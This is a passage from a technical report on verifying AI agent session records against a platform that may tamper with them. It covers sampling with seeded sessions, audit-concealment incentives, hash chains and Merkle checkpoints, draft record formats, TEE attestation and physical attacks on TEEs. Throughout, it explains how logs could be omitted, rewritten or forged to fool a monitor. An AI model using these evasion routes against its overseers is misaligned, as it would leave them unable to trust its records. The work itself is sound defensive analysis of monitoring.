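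Partial recognition also weakens the test. Suppose the platform wants to omit 1% of sessions but recognises and keeps 90% of the seeded ones it would otherwise omit. The omission rate among seeded sessions falls to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 300 is missing falls from 95% to 26%. The upper bound from 100 complete sessions rises from about 3% to about 30%, because a 30% omission rate among real sessions would produce a 3% rate among seeded ones. The monitor cannot calculate the correct bound because it does not know what share of seeded sessions the platform recognises.

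The platform could recognize a seeded session from many signs, such as a new account, a repeated prompt, a regular start time or a network address that the monitor also uses to download its exports. Seeded sessions are harder to recognize if ordinary staff run them from their normal accounts, with tasks adapted from real work.

#### When the platform omits selectively

A platform may have no reason to hide a harmless session. Suppose that 100 of its 10,000 sessions contain a violation and it omits only those. The overall omission rate is 1%, but if the monitor seeds 300 harmless sessions, all of them will appear in the record. The 95% figure does not apply here because omission depends on content. The 3% bound covers only sessions like the ones the monitor started.

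The monitor can include sessions that appear damaging, such as one where the agent sends an unapproved email to an address the monitor secretly controls. Staff can also file complaints about some of these sessions, in case the platform removes only sessions that lead to complaints. These tests need the customer's permission and should not expose anyone else's data. They cover only the kinds of damage the monitor thought of.

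A better test for selective omission uses real sessions. The customer captures sessions on its own side, for example in the client, and the monitor later chooses 300 of them at random without telling the platform which ones. Each has a 1% chance of being among the omitted sessions, whatever the platform's reason for omitting them, so the 95% figure applies again. This works only if the capture covers every session in scope and the platform can't tell which sessions the customer has captured.

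With a full capture, the monitor could also compare every session instead of a sample, which may be necessary to find rare omissions. If the platform removed one session out of 10,000, the monitor would need to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### More frequent audits and concealment

A monitor might try to make up for weak tests by running them more often. In a model by the economists Gans and Holden (2026, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35878), more frequent audits deter some of a company's violations and lead to more concealment of the rest.

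A simple example, which is not their model, shows how both effects can occur together. Each of 100 companies has one opportunity to commit a violation. The first would gain $1,000 from it, the second $2,000, and so on up to $100,000. An auditor who finds a violation imposes a $100,000 penalty. An audit always finds an open violation, but a company can pay $10,000 to conceal it, which reduces the chance that an audit finds it to 20%. The companies know how often audits happen and care only about their expected profit, so each commits its violation in the cheaper way if the gain exceeds the expected cost.

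When the auditor checks 10% of companies, an open violation has an expected cost of $10,000. A concealed one has an expected cost of $12,000, which is $10,000 to conceal it plus $2,000 in expected penalties. So no company conceals its violation, and the 90 companies with more than $10,000 to gain commit open violations. When the auditor checks half of the companies, the expected cost is $50,000 for an open violation but only $20,000 for a concealed one. Eighty companies still commit a violation, and all of them conceal it.

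| | 10% of companies audited | 50% audited | 50% audited, with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Concealed violations | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Violations the audits would find on average | 9 | 8 | 25 |

The more frequent audits prevent ten violations. But the auditor now finds violations in 8 of 50 companies instead of 9 of 10, and could wrongly conclude that misconduct has almost disappeared. The same ambiguity arises when a monitor's findings fall after it starts checking more often.

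The last column shows the case where comparison with outside records raises the chance of finding a concealed violation from 20% to 90%. Concealing a violation then has an expected cost of $55,000, compared with $50,000 for an open violation, so no company pays to conceal one. Under these assumptions, the monitor gains much more from better detection than from more frequent audits. This result depends on the invented costs, and it would change if companies could cheaply conceal their actions from the outside records too.

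## Fixing a record in time with checkpoints held by outsiders

The methods so far need little or no help from the platform. A willing platform can also give outsiders checkpoints while a session runs, which limits its ability to rebuild its hash chain.

Suppose the platform hash-chains and signs the eight entries of the folder session, then decides a week later to hide event 7, the deletion of the client archive. It can remove the entry, rebuild the chain and sign the new final hash with the same key. Anyone who receives only the new version will find an unbroken chain of seven entries with a valid signature.

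This fails if the user already holds a signed checkpoint that gives the session's identifier, the number of entries and the hash. The table shows which of the earlier changes to the folder session a checkpoint would expose if the platform made them after issuing it.

| Checkpoint the user holds | Event 5 altered | Event 7 omitted | End cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| After event 4 | No | No | No |
| After event 6 | Yes | No | No |
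| After event 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The checkpoint after event 6 does not expose the shortened version, because that version contains exactly the six entries the checkpoint covers. The platform can rewrite anything after the latest checkpoint. It can also leave an event out before hashing, which no checkpoint can reveal.

The platform's signature on the checkpoint lets the user convince other people that the hash came from the platform, which could otherwise claim that the user invented it. The user should also store checkpoints where the platform's software cannot reach them, since an update to the platform's app could delete them.

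### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to stop a timestamping service from backdating documents for a favoured client. In their scheme, each certificate contains data from the one before it, and the clients keep the certificates:

1. A client sends its name, ID*ₙ*, and the hash of its document, *yₙ*. This is request number *n*.
2. The service writes a certificate with the number *n*, the time *tₙ*, the client's name, the hash and some linking data: *Lₙ* = (*tₙ₋₁*, ID*ₙ₋₁*, *yₙ₋₁*, H(*Lₙ₋₁*)).
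3. The service signs the certificate and returns it. When the next request arrives, it also tells the client who sent that request.
4. Anyone who doubts certificate *n* can ask the next client for certificate *n* + 1, whose linking data must contain *yₙ* and H(*Lₙ*). A suspicious challenger can continue along the chain in either direction.

Suppose a platform submits a checkpoint to a timestamping service at 11:00 as request 501, and a law firm makes request 502. A week later, the platform persuades the service to replace certificate 501 with one for a different checkpoint. The law firm's certificate still contains the original hash. To hide the switch, the service would have to invent a chain of clients longer than even the most persistent challenger would follow. Surety, a company Haber and Stornetta founded, made this even harder by printing a hash of its recent certificates in *The New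 York Times* every week from 1995.

A timestamp shows that a hash existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A platform could timestamp both the true folder session and the version without event 7 on the same day, and later produce whichever suits it. To prevent this, readers need a way to see every checkpoint the platform has issued for a session.

### Forward integrity

A logging system that keeps replacing its secret key can protect entries that no checkpoint covers yet from someone who breaks into the log later. This is called forward integrity. Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, divide time into periods and change the key at the end of each one.

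Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, change the key after every entry. The logging system first shares a secret *A₀* with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry *j*, with content *Dⱼ* and current secret *Aⱼ*, it then does the following (in slightly simplified form):

1. It derives an encryption key from *Aⱼ* and encrypts *Dⱼ*, which gives *Eⱼ*.
2. It extends the hash chain: *Yⱼ* = H(*Yⱼ₋₁*, *Eⱼ*).
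3. It computes a message authentication code over the chain: *Zⱼ* = MAC(*Aⱼ*, *Yⱼ*).
4. It computes *Aⱼ₊₁* = H(*Aⱼ*) and erases *Aⱼ*.

The trusted machine can later compute every key from *A₀* and check each *Zⱼ*. An intruder who arrives just before entry 100 finds *A₁₀₀* but cannot compute *A₉₉* from it, so any change to entries 0 to 99 will fail the check. The intruder can still forge everything from entry 100 onwards. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a 2026 design for logging agents' actions, likewise protects what the system wrote before a break-in but does not guarantee that later entries are true.

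The scheme depends on the logging system erasing its old keys, which an outsider can't check. The outsider who holds *A₀* could also forge entries, so a valid code does not prove to a court who wrote an entry. Forward integrity therefore suits a monitor who believes the platform recorded honestly at the time but worries that an employee or intruder changed the log afterwards.

### Tree-based logs

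Checking one old entry in a hash chain takes a lot of data because the reader must recompute every link from that entry to the checkpoint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million events, where proving that the log contains a particular event could take 800 MB with a chain but needed only 3 KB with the paper's tree-based log.

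The tree, often called a Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs. Here is one for the eight events of the folder session:

```
                    root
            A                   B
        C       D           E       F
       1 2     3 4         5 6     7 8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the events. C is the hash of the first two, D of the next two, and so on. A is the hash of C and D, B is the hash of E and F, and the root is the hash of A and B. The platform signs the root together with the number of events to create the checkpoint.

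**Inclusion proof.** Suppose a regulator holds this checkpoint, and the user wants to prove that the record contained event 7, the deletion of the archive. The user, or the platform, supplies the text of event 7 and three hashes: event 8, E and A. The regulator then computes:

1. the hash of event 7 from its text;
2. F, from the hashes of events 7 and 8;
3. B, from E and F;
4. the root, from A and B.

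If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, event 7 was in the record. A false version of event 7 would give a different root.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. A log of eight events has three levels, since 8 = 2³. A log of 1,048,576 events has 20 levels, since 1,048,576 = 2²⁰, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the number of events adds only one hash.

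A platform could therefore put thousands of customers' sessions in one tree and still prove a single event without revealing the others. But some events are easy to guess. A reader who receives the hash of event 5 could hash "User: no" and "User: yes" and see which one matches. The platform can prevent this by adding random data to each event before hashing it, and revealing that data only with the event.

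An inclusion proof also gives no information about events it doesn't cover. To claim that the log contains no other deletion, the monitor has to read every event in the relevant session and confirm that the number of events matches the checkpoint.

**Consistency proof.** The second kind of proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the user has a checkpoint from after event 6. At that time the tree had only two complete parts, A and E, so the old root was H(A, E). After event 8, the root is H(A, H(E, F)). The platform sends A, E and F, and the user checks both equations:

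- H(A, E) must equal the old root.
- H(A, H(E, F)) must equal the new root.

If the platform changed event 5 between the two checkpoints, the hash E would change too. The proof would then fail the first check if the platform sent the new E, and the second if it sent the old one. A consistency proof for a log of 1,048,576 events needs at most 21 hashes. The proof detects only changes to recorded entries, so a false event added after event 6 would pass.

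### Comparing checkpoints to detect equivocation

Suppose the platform gives the user the full folder session and gives the regulator the version without event 7, each with a signed checkpoint. If the user and regulator compare checkpoints, they find that the user's covers eight entries and the regulator's seven, and they can ask the platform for a consistency proof between them. The platform cannot produce one, because the seventh entry differs. If the checkpoints had covered the same number of entries with different hashes, the signatures alone would have proved the equivocation.

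Readers do not have to compare checkpoints every day. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a file store whose server may lie to its users. Each time users change a file, they sign a list of the latest version number they have seen from each user. Suppose Ben makes his sixth change and signs "Anna 2, Ben 6". The server hides this from Anna, who makes her third change and signs "Anna 3, Ben 5". Neither list can come after the other, because each has the higher number for the person who signed it.

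From then on, the server has to hide Anna's and Ben's later changes from each other, because if it ever shows one of them a later change by the other, their software will detect the conflict. This property is called fork consistency. A single message between Anna and Ben by another route, such as a phone call, is also enough to expose the server's lie.

Readers of session records can get a similar benefit if each keeps the latest checkpoint and requires a consistency proof with every new one. If a platform has shown a regulator the version without event 7, it must then build every later checkpoint for that regulator on that false version.

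**Certificate Transparency** applies these methods on a large scale. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) designed it for the certificates that tell a browser which website it has reached. A log receives a certificate and returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. The log regularly signs the root of its tree. Anyone can request inclusion and consistency proofs, or download every certificate and look for ones that should not exist. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in these logs that the security company Symantec had issued without a request from Google.

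Google could recognise the false certificate because certificates are public and a website's owner knows which ones it requested. Session records are usually private, so a platform would publish only the checkpoints. The public could check that the platform had added entries to the log without changing earlier ones, but only someone with the session's content could notice a false entry.

**Independent witnesses** can compare checkpoints on the readers' behalf. IETF's *Agent Record* (2026), a draft proposal for a registry of agents' records, states that the registry is not a trusted party. Witnesses check that each new checkpoint is consistent with earlier ones, countersign it, and publish the countersignatures outside the registry's control. They can do this without seeing the records' contents.

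The number of signatures that readers require determines how many witnesses the platform would have to corrupt. Suppose there are *w* witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint only if it has at least *k* signatures. If the platform gets two conflicting checkpoints accepted, at least 2*k* − *w* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness may be enough. Requiring four signatures raises the minimum to three, but then the log could not issue valid checkpoints if two witnesses went offline.

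The platform should not choose the witnesses for each checkpoint. Haber and Stornetta solved this problem in their second scheme by using the document's own hash to pick the signers pseudorandomly from a large group of clients.

A platform can also publish checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Everyone who knows where on the ledger to look then sees the same list of checkpoints.

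### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues combine checkpoints with financial compensation. The agent's provider makes promises about how the agent will behave, deposits funds, and pays the user if the record shows a broken promise. The design gives the user more evidence during the session than most others do.

Each promise is a rule that a program can check against the session record, such as "send email only to the addresses on this list". The provider registers the hash of the rule and the size of the payment in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the deposit and pays it out under fixed conditions. The provider cannot change the rule afterwards without registering a new promise. The prototype has five kinds of rule: permission before destructive actions, limits on where the agent may act, approved payees and amounts, approved recipients of data, and caps on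 repeated actions.

The recording software runs inside the harness and works as follows:

1. At the start of a session it creates a new signing key. The provider registers the matching public key on the ledger, together with the address to which any payment should go.
2. Before each tool call, the software signs a "pre-action checkpoint" that commits to the tool and its arguments. The tool runs only after the user's client has checked and stored this checkpoint.
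3. After the call, the software adds a record with the result and sends the user a signed checkpoint containing the session identifier, the number of records *n* and the hash *hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, H(*Tₙ*)), where *Tₙ* is the new record. It does the same for other records, such as approvals.
4. The client keeps a checkpoint only if the signature is valid, the count has risen by one and the hash extends the previous one.
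5. By default, the software also publishes a checkpoint on the ledger after ten new records, or once the oldest unpublished record is 30 seconds old. This protects users who keep no checkpoints of their own.
6. When the session ends, it publishes a hash of the complete stored record.

Step 2 covers a gap in ordinary checkpoints. The software writes a record only after the tool call finishes, so without this step a provider could run the call and never sign its record.

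The provider keeps the records. A user who suspects a violation files a claim, pays a small bond and attaches the newest signed checkpoint. An independent verifier compares the provider's record with the final hash, every published checkpoint and the user's checkpoint. If the provider does not supply a matching record within three days, it loses the claim. Otherwise the verifier runs the rule on the record. If the rule was broken, the user gets the payment and the bond back; if not, the provider gets the bond.

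Hua and colleagues filed 16 test claims on Base, a low-cost blockchain network built on Ethereum. In two of them, the agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider deleted that event before publishing any hash. The verifier found no violation in the claim without a user checkpoint, but in the other, the stored record could not reproduce the hash the user held, and the provider lost the claim. The remaining 14 claims also came out as intended, including one where the provider had altered evidence after the final commitment and one where the final record contradicted an earlier checkpoint.

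#### How many violations the rules caught

The researchers tested the rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains attacks meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as sending money to the attacker. In τ³-bench, customer-service agents have to follow a company's policies. ClawsBench gives agents office tasks in simulated workplace services. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they also modified the harness to record more information in a structured form, such as the user's approval of an exact tool call.

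| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected with original harness | Detected with updated harness | False alarms with updated harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not updated | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The overall false-positive rate with the original harness was slightly lower, at 6.7%.

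The combined detection rate depends heavily on AgentDojo, where checking against a list of permitted recipients catches most attacks. Outside AgentDojo, the original harness recorded enough to detect only 52 of 282 violations (18%). Many rules in τ³-bench depend on what a customer agreed to in conversation, which a simple program can't reliably interpret. Ordinary language also caused most of the false alarms. In one case, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request, but the rule flagged the email because her address was not on the structured list.

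The reference labels for τ³-bench and ClawsBench came from a majority vote of three language models on each run. In a sample of 30 runs from each, the majority agreed with human reviewers on 27 runs for τ³-bench and 24 for ClawsBench. The reviewers found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, and the models found only one of those, so the ClawsBench results are weak evidence of how well violations are detected.

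These rates also come from records that nobody had falsified, so they measure how often a rule recognised a violation rather than protection against false records. The evidence that checkpoints expose tampering comes from the mathematics and a few of the 16 test claims.

#### Costs and delays

Recording and publishing added less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 with signed checkpoints for the user. In OpenClaw, one of the two harnesses tested, the signed checkpoints accounted for 49 milliseconds, about 1.3% of the 3.8 seconds the agent took per tool call in the ClawsBench runs. Ledger fees for a session of 20 file writes were about half a cent or less. Filing a claim cost another half a cent, and the verdict cost about 0.2 cents. The verifier took about a third of a second to check a record with 10,000 entries.

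Publication on the ledger was slower. With the default setting, a record waited about 12 seconds on average, and the longest wait in a session averaged 34 seconds for Hermes, the other harness. During this time, a user is exposed unless they keep checkpoints, which give them a signed commitment to each call before it runs.

A user normally has to file a claim within 30 days of the session's final commitment, and can withdraw it and recover the bond if the verifier has not decided after ten days. A monitor who discovers a problem months later could still use the checkpoints as evidence but could not collect a payment.

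#### The assumption of faithful recording

Hua and colleagues trust the provider to record every route by which the agent can call a tool, and to record the calls and results truthfully. They explicitly exclude attacks that modify the harness.

Checkpoints held by outsiders do not protect against a modified harness, which is the most serious case for a monitor who distrusts the platform. Such a harness could run a tool without sending the pre-action checkpoint or writing a record. It could also put a false result in the record before signing it, leaving the user with valid checkpoints of a false record. Running the signing software in protected hardware could reduce this risk.

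A faithful recording can still miss the important facts. If an agent uses a command shell, the system can check that the user approved the exact command, but not what the command did. Hua and colleagues discuss a reported case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol misread a folder variable and deleted the user's home directory. A rule could have required approval for the command, but it could not have identified which files the command would delete.

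A provider that knows how to trigger a violation could empty the deposit by doing so in its own sessions and paying the money back to itself before real users file claims. The ledger would show the empty reserve, but those users would not be compensated.

### Publishing tree roots with *Agent Flight Recorder*

*Agent Flight Recorder* groups events into batches, called epochs, and builds a tree over each one. For epoch *t*, it publishes the hash *Rₜ* = H(*Mₜ*, *Rₜ₋₁*), where *Mₜ* is the root of the epoch's tree and *Rₜ₋₁* is the previous epoch's hash, so a missing epoch breaks the chain. Only the 32-byte hash *Rₜ* and a pointer to the previous one go on the ledger. The system uses no deposit and does not send checkpoints to the user.

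The recorder stores the content of each event separately and encrypts each one with a different key. An auditor investigating three events can receive the keys to those events without being able to read the others in the batch.

In a test with an artificial log of 10,000 events, the researchers edited, deleted or moved events at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only the changes to the final event, because no later event could reveal them. The tree caught all of them. Neither the chain nor the tree detected a second, internally consistent version of the log, but comparing that version with the hashes on the ledger exposed it at all ten positions.

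More frequent publication costs more but leaves less of the log open to rewriting. The researchers measured the work each publication required on a test network and estimated the fees for 100,000 events at one event per second:

| Events per epoch | Exposed interval | Estimated fees on a low-cost network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

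Publishing on Ethereum itself would cost 3,000 times as much. The recording software added about 48 microseconds to a typical event, which is negligible for most tools.

The paper argues that, of the options it examined, only a public ledger doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They still have to know which address on the ledger belongs to the recorder. The operator publishes that address, so a platform could give two readers different ones. Readers should therefore compare addresses as well as hashes. The paper also acknowledges that an operator can delay publication, and that the hash can't recover a record if the operator loses the content. Someone outside has to watch for late publications and keep copies.

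### Draft formats for signed agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has received two draft proposals for a common format. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by publishing it. Drafts expire within six months unless their authors replace them.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines one format for records from different vendors. The format covers messages, tool calls, results and reasoning, and adds an optional signed envelope. The first version expired on 29 August 2026, and the second is dated 31 August. It is still a proposal from its three authors. vCon is a container for recorded conversations, and IETF minutes from July list a presentation to the group that develops it about using the format as a possible extension. A companion IETF draft describes how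 to put the agent's record inside a signed vCon.

Birkholz and colleagues write in the security section of their draft that a valid signature shows who produced a record but not whether it is true, and that "modifications before signing cannot be detected". This contradicts their slides for an earlier meeting, in which they promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", more than the format can deliver.

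The draft requires software that builds a record during a conversation to sign it only at the end or at defined checkpoints. A platform that signs only at the end can rewrite the record until then. The envelope can hold optional receipts from an outside transparency service, which would give someone else evidence of the record's hash.

A monitor should also compare the envelope's summary (the session identifier, vendor and start time) with the signed content. The signature does not cover the summary, so someone could attach a false one to a genuine record.

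*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a single archive file containing a hash-chained log, an optional signature, the signer's public key and a script that checks them. The current draft, an individual submission from Stone of the company SwarmSync.AI, expires on 8 March 2027.

Its hash chain leaves out most of what a monitor would want to protect. Each row's hash covers the tool's name, the time, the cost and a few identifiers, but not the tool's inputs, outputs or errors. In the folder session, someone could change event 7 so that the agent appeared to delete an ordinary test file instead of the archive, and both the chain and the signature would still verify. Stone left this content out of the hash so that software could shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* gets a similar benefit more safely by storing the content elsewhere and including a hash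 of it in the chain.

The same problem affects a feature for agents that run code in a web browser. The draft says storing the code and its hash provides cryptographic proof of what ran, but both are stored in the unprotected inputs. A monitor that receives such an archive should immediately hash the whole file and timestamp that hash. This makes later changes to the contents detectable, but not changes made before the timestamp.

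The signature also offers limited assurance. Anyone can edit an unsigned log and recompute the chain. Even if the log is signed, the monitor needs to confirm the public key by another route, because a forger could replace both the signature and the key in the archive. The monitor should run its own copy of the checking software for the same reason. The included script skips the signature check if the necessary software is missing, so a successful result may mean only that the chain was intact.

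Stone acknowledges that an agent controlling its own logging could build a false but consistent chain from the start. For important uses, the draft recommends a separate logging process or an outside logging service.

The four designs place the signing key and the checkpoint in different hands:

| Design | Who signs | Who holds the checkpoint | What the monitor still has to trust | Status in October 2026 |
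|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent insurance, by Hua and colleagues | Recording software in the provider's harness, with a key for each session | The user after every record, and a public ledger periodically | The provider's recording, the verifier and the ledger | Research prototype, tested on a live network |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | The operator's software, when it publishes each epoch | A public ledger | That every action reaches the recorder, that the operator publishes on time, and that someone keeps the content | Research prototype, with publication tested on a test network |
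| Conversation records, by Birkholz and colleagues | Whoever operates the recording system | No outsider by default; a transparency service if the operator uses one | The recording, the signing key and, without an outside service, the times | Individual IETF draft, second version |
| AIVS, by Stone | Whoever exports the archive, if anyone | Nobody outside, unless the recipient keeps a hash | The recording, the key's owner, the times, and the inputs and outputs | Individual IETF draft |

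A customer could combine the better parts of these designs by asking the platform to use the common record format and to send a signed checkpoint to the customer's own system after every entry. An auditor or regulator could receive the same checkpoints without seeing any content. In a dispute, they could compare hashes before anyone had to disclose the session.

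## Using attested hardware and recomputation to test a record

Checkpoints can't expose an entry that the platform's harness falsified before hashing it. To test for that, a monitor needs evidence about the software and the model that produced the entry. With attested hardware, the processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running. Recomputation runs the model again on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the record.

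Both methods need the platform's help. For attested hardware, the platform has to run its harness on processors that support attestation, publish the harness's code and pass on the processors' attestations. For recomputation, it has to give a verifier the exact inputs, access to the model and usually some data saved during the original run.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the administrator's software. Intel sells versions called SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one called SEV-SNP. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a second kind of hardware, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what a computer loads as it starts. Both can support remote attestation, which lets someone check a machine's software without visiting the machine. The process has four steps:

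1. **Measured start-up.** The machine hashes each component before running it and adds the hash to a register. If the register holds *r*, its new value is H(*r*, H(component)), so the final value depends on every component and on their order. A TEE can instead hash a whole program as it loads. The resulting value is called the measurement.
2. **Signed statement.** The monitor sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a short field that the program can fill in. Certificates from the manufacturer or cloud provider show that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware.
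3. **Check against published software.** The monitor, or an expert it trusts, reads the published code, builds the program and computes the measurement. This has to match the one in the statement, which is possible only if the same code always builds into the same file.
4. **Release of a signing key.** A key service outside the platform checks the statement, then sends a signing key that only the attested program can decrypt. The program signs its log entries with that key. Alternatively, the program creates its own key and puts a hash of the public half in the statement's free field.

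After step 4, a valid signature on an entry shows that the published program wrote it, as long as nobody has extracted the key. If the platform ran the key service, it could give itself the key and sign any entry.

The random number in step 2 stops the platform from reusing an old statement after changing its software, but only if the checking program enforces this rule. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in how a widely used open-source checker enforces it.

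Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried the process on a record of an agent's action. He put a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh random number into a TPM's signed statement, and a stand-in for the model's hash into one of the TPM's registers. The check accepted the correct combination and reported a mismatch when he changed the model's hash. It also rejected an old statement sent in response to a new random number, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement. Because the TPM was emulated in software and the action was invented, the test shows that the steps work together, but not that any real chip is secure.

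Some systems use the word "attestation" for a much weaker check. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a program compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions just before each run. This check runs inside the same process and produces no signed report, so an outsider must still trust whoever runs that process. A monitor should ask which hardware signs the attestation and who checks it.

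Platform signatures on model output can cause similar confusion. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Google sign blocks of a model's reasoning so that their servers can recognise them when the harness sends them back. These signatures help the companies detect changes, but they do not let a third party verify where the text came from.

Apple uses attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software, with each release entered in a public append-only log. Researchers can inspect every production version and compare it with the logged measurements, according to the announcement quoted by 9to5Mac. A platform could publish its harness in the same way. But Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*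 describes a system for keeping users' data private, even from Apple, not for recording what an agent did. Apple also designs the chips, so a monitor who distrusted Apple would gain less assurance from their attestations than from those of another manufacturer's chips.

### Running the harness and its log inside

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a complete agent in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. They wanted developers to be able to prove that a published safety filter had checked a reply, while keeping their prompts and settings private. The TEE measures a public outer program that contains the filter. This program then loads the private agent, whose inputs and outputs all pass through the outer program. For each reply, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's request and the reply.

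A monitor could ask for the same arrangement with a recorder in place of the filter. The platform would keep its prompts secret, but anyone could read the code that writes the log. This would address the main weakness of the insurance scheme by Hua and colleagues, which depends on trust in the provider's recording software. It would also have kept the falsified aider records in Dai and colleagues' experiment from passing as genuine, because the code that removed or invented replies would have changed the measurement.

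Jin and colleagues tested three kinds of tampering. The check detected a changed line in the filter's code in 10 of 10 attempts, a changed byte in the signed statement in 100 of 100, and a changed reply in 100 of 100. Running inside the TEE made the filter and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. Producing each statement took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The TEE needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 instead of $8 for a month of continuous use.

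The TEE does not measure the private agent, so an agent that can run its own commands inside the protected area might bypass or alter the recorder, which is the outer program. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text such as prompts. An agent that needs a command shell would then have to run the shell in a separate environment, and the recorder would log what passes between the two.

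The table shows what a monitor could expect from an attested recorder if the hardware is sound.

| What goes wrong | Effect of the attested recorder |
|---|---|
| The platform changes the harness to omit or invent replies | The measurement no longer matches |
| An employee edits a stored entry | The signature fails |
| An employee deletes the latest entries | No protection without a checkpoint held outside |
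| A tool on another machine returns a false result | The recorder faithfully logs the false result |
| An outside vendor substitutes a cheaper model | The recorder faithfully logs the cheaper model's reply |
| The platform runs the session on an ordinary server | No attested record exists, and nothing reveals the session |

The fourth and fifth rows apply to the test by Jin and colleagues, in which the model, GPT-5.1, ran on another company's servers, as some tools could. The outer program can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but it can't verify what happens there. A vendor could run the model itself in attested hardware, since some Nvidia AI processors have protected modes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting TEEs to language models a significant engineering challenge, partly because the models need so much memory.

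The service that carries out a tool call can sign its own record of the result. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service encrypt a receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, sign it, and send it to a public log. The owner can then look it up by the hash of the access token the agent used, without asking the platform. This covers only services that agree to issue receipts.

An agent may also gain tools during a session. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can do this undetected, because the measurement describes the program as it was at the start. The recorder should therefore log every change to the list of tools as well as every tool call.

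The completeness limit in the last row of the table also applies to TRACE, a draft format that binds the model's identity, a measurement of the software and a hash of the tool transcript into one record, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). A customer can narrow this gap for its own systems by having its gateway accept calls only from a program that holds the key released in step 4. An agent on an ordinary server then cannot reach those systems through the gateway, but the customer still could not see its activity elsewhere.

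### The host's physical access

Attestation depends on secret keys inside the processor, and the platform may keep that processor in its own building. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that someone with physical access to a server could carry out: Battering RAM, WireTap, and TEE.fail. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports the costs of the first two, and The Hacker News (2025) reports the cost of TEE.fail.

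| Attack | Hardware affected | What the researchers achieved | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed data in memory protected by SGX | Under $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Extracted the key that signs attestation statements and forged valid ones | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted secret keys, in some cases attestation keys from fully updated machines | Under $1,000 |

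TEE.fail also showed that someone with the extracted keys could defeat the protected mode of Nvidia's AI processors and run AI work without protection.

For a session record, a stolen attestation key is worse than a data leak, because a platform with the key could run a modified harness on an ordinary server and sign a statement containing the published harness's measurement. The monitor would find a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh random number, so every log entry signed under that statement would look genuine.

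The manufacturers do not consider these attacks product failures. Intel acknowledged WireTap but said an attack requiring physical access was outside the products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. Intel makes the same point in its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

Intel's position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's owner but no one else. But the TEE.fail team's summary, on a Georgia Tech page, describes these products as offering integrity to people who send data to remote servers they do not control. A monitor who doubts a platform is in the same situation as those people, and the platform itself may be the attacker Intel excludes.

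The value of an attestation therefore depends on who has custody of the machine. If the platform rents its servers from a cloud company, it would need that company's help, or an intruder in the data centre, to carry out a physical attack. Jin and colleagues state that they trust Amazon. If the platform owns the data centre, the $1,000 cost of the attack equipment will not deter it, though it would still need skilled staff who kept quiet. In that case, the attested log should not count as grade 3 evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because the platform could have fabricated entries before signing them. The log would still protect well against an employee who has an administrator's password but no access to the building.

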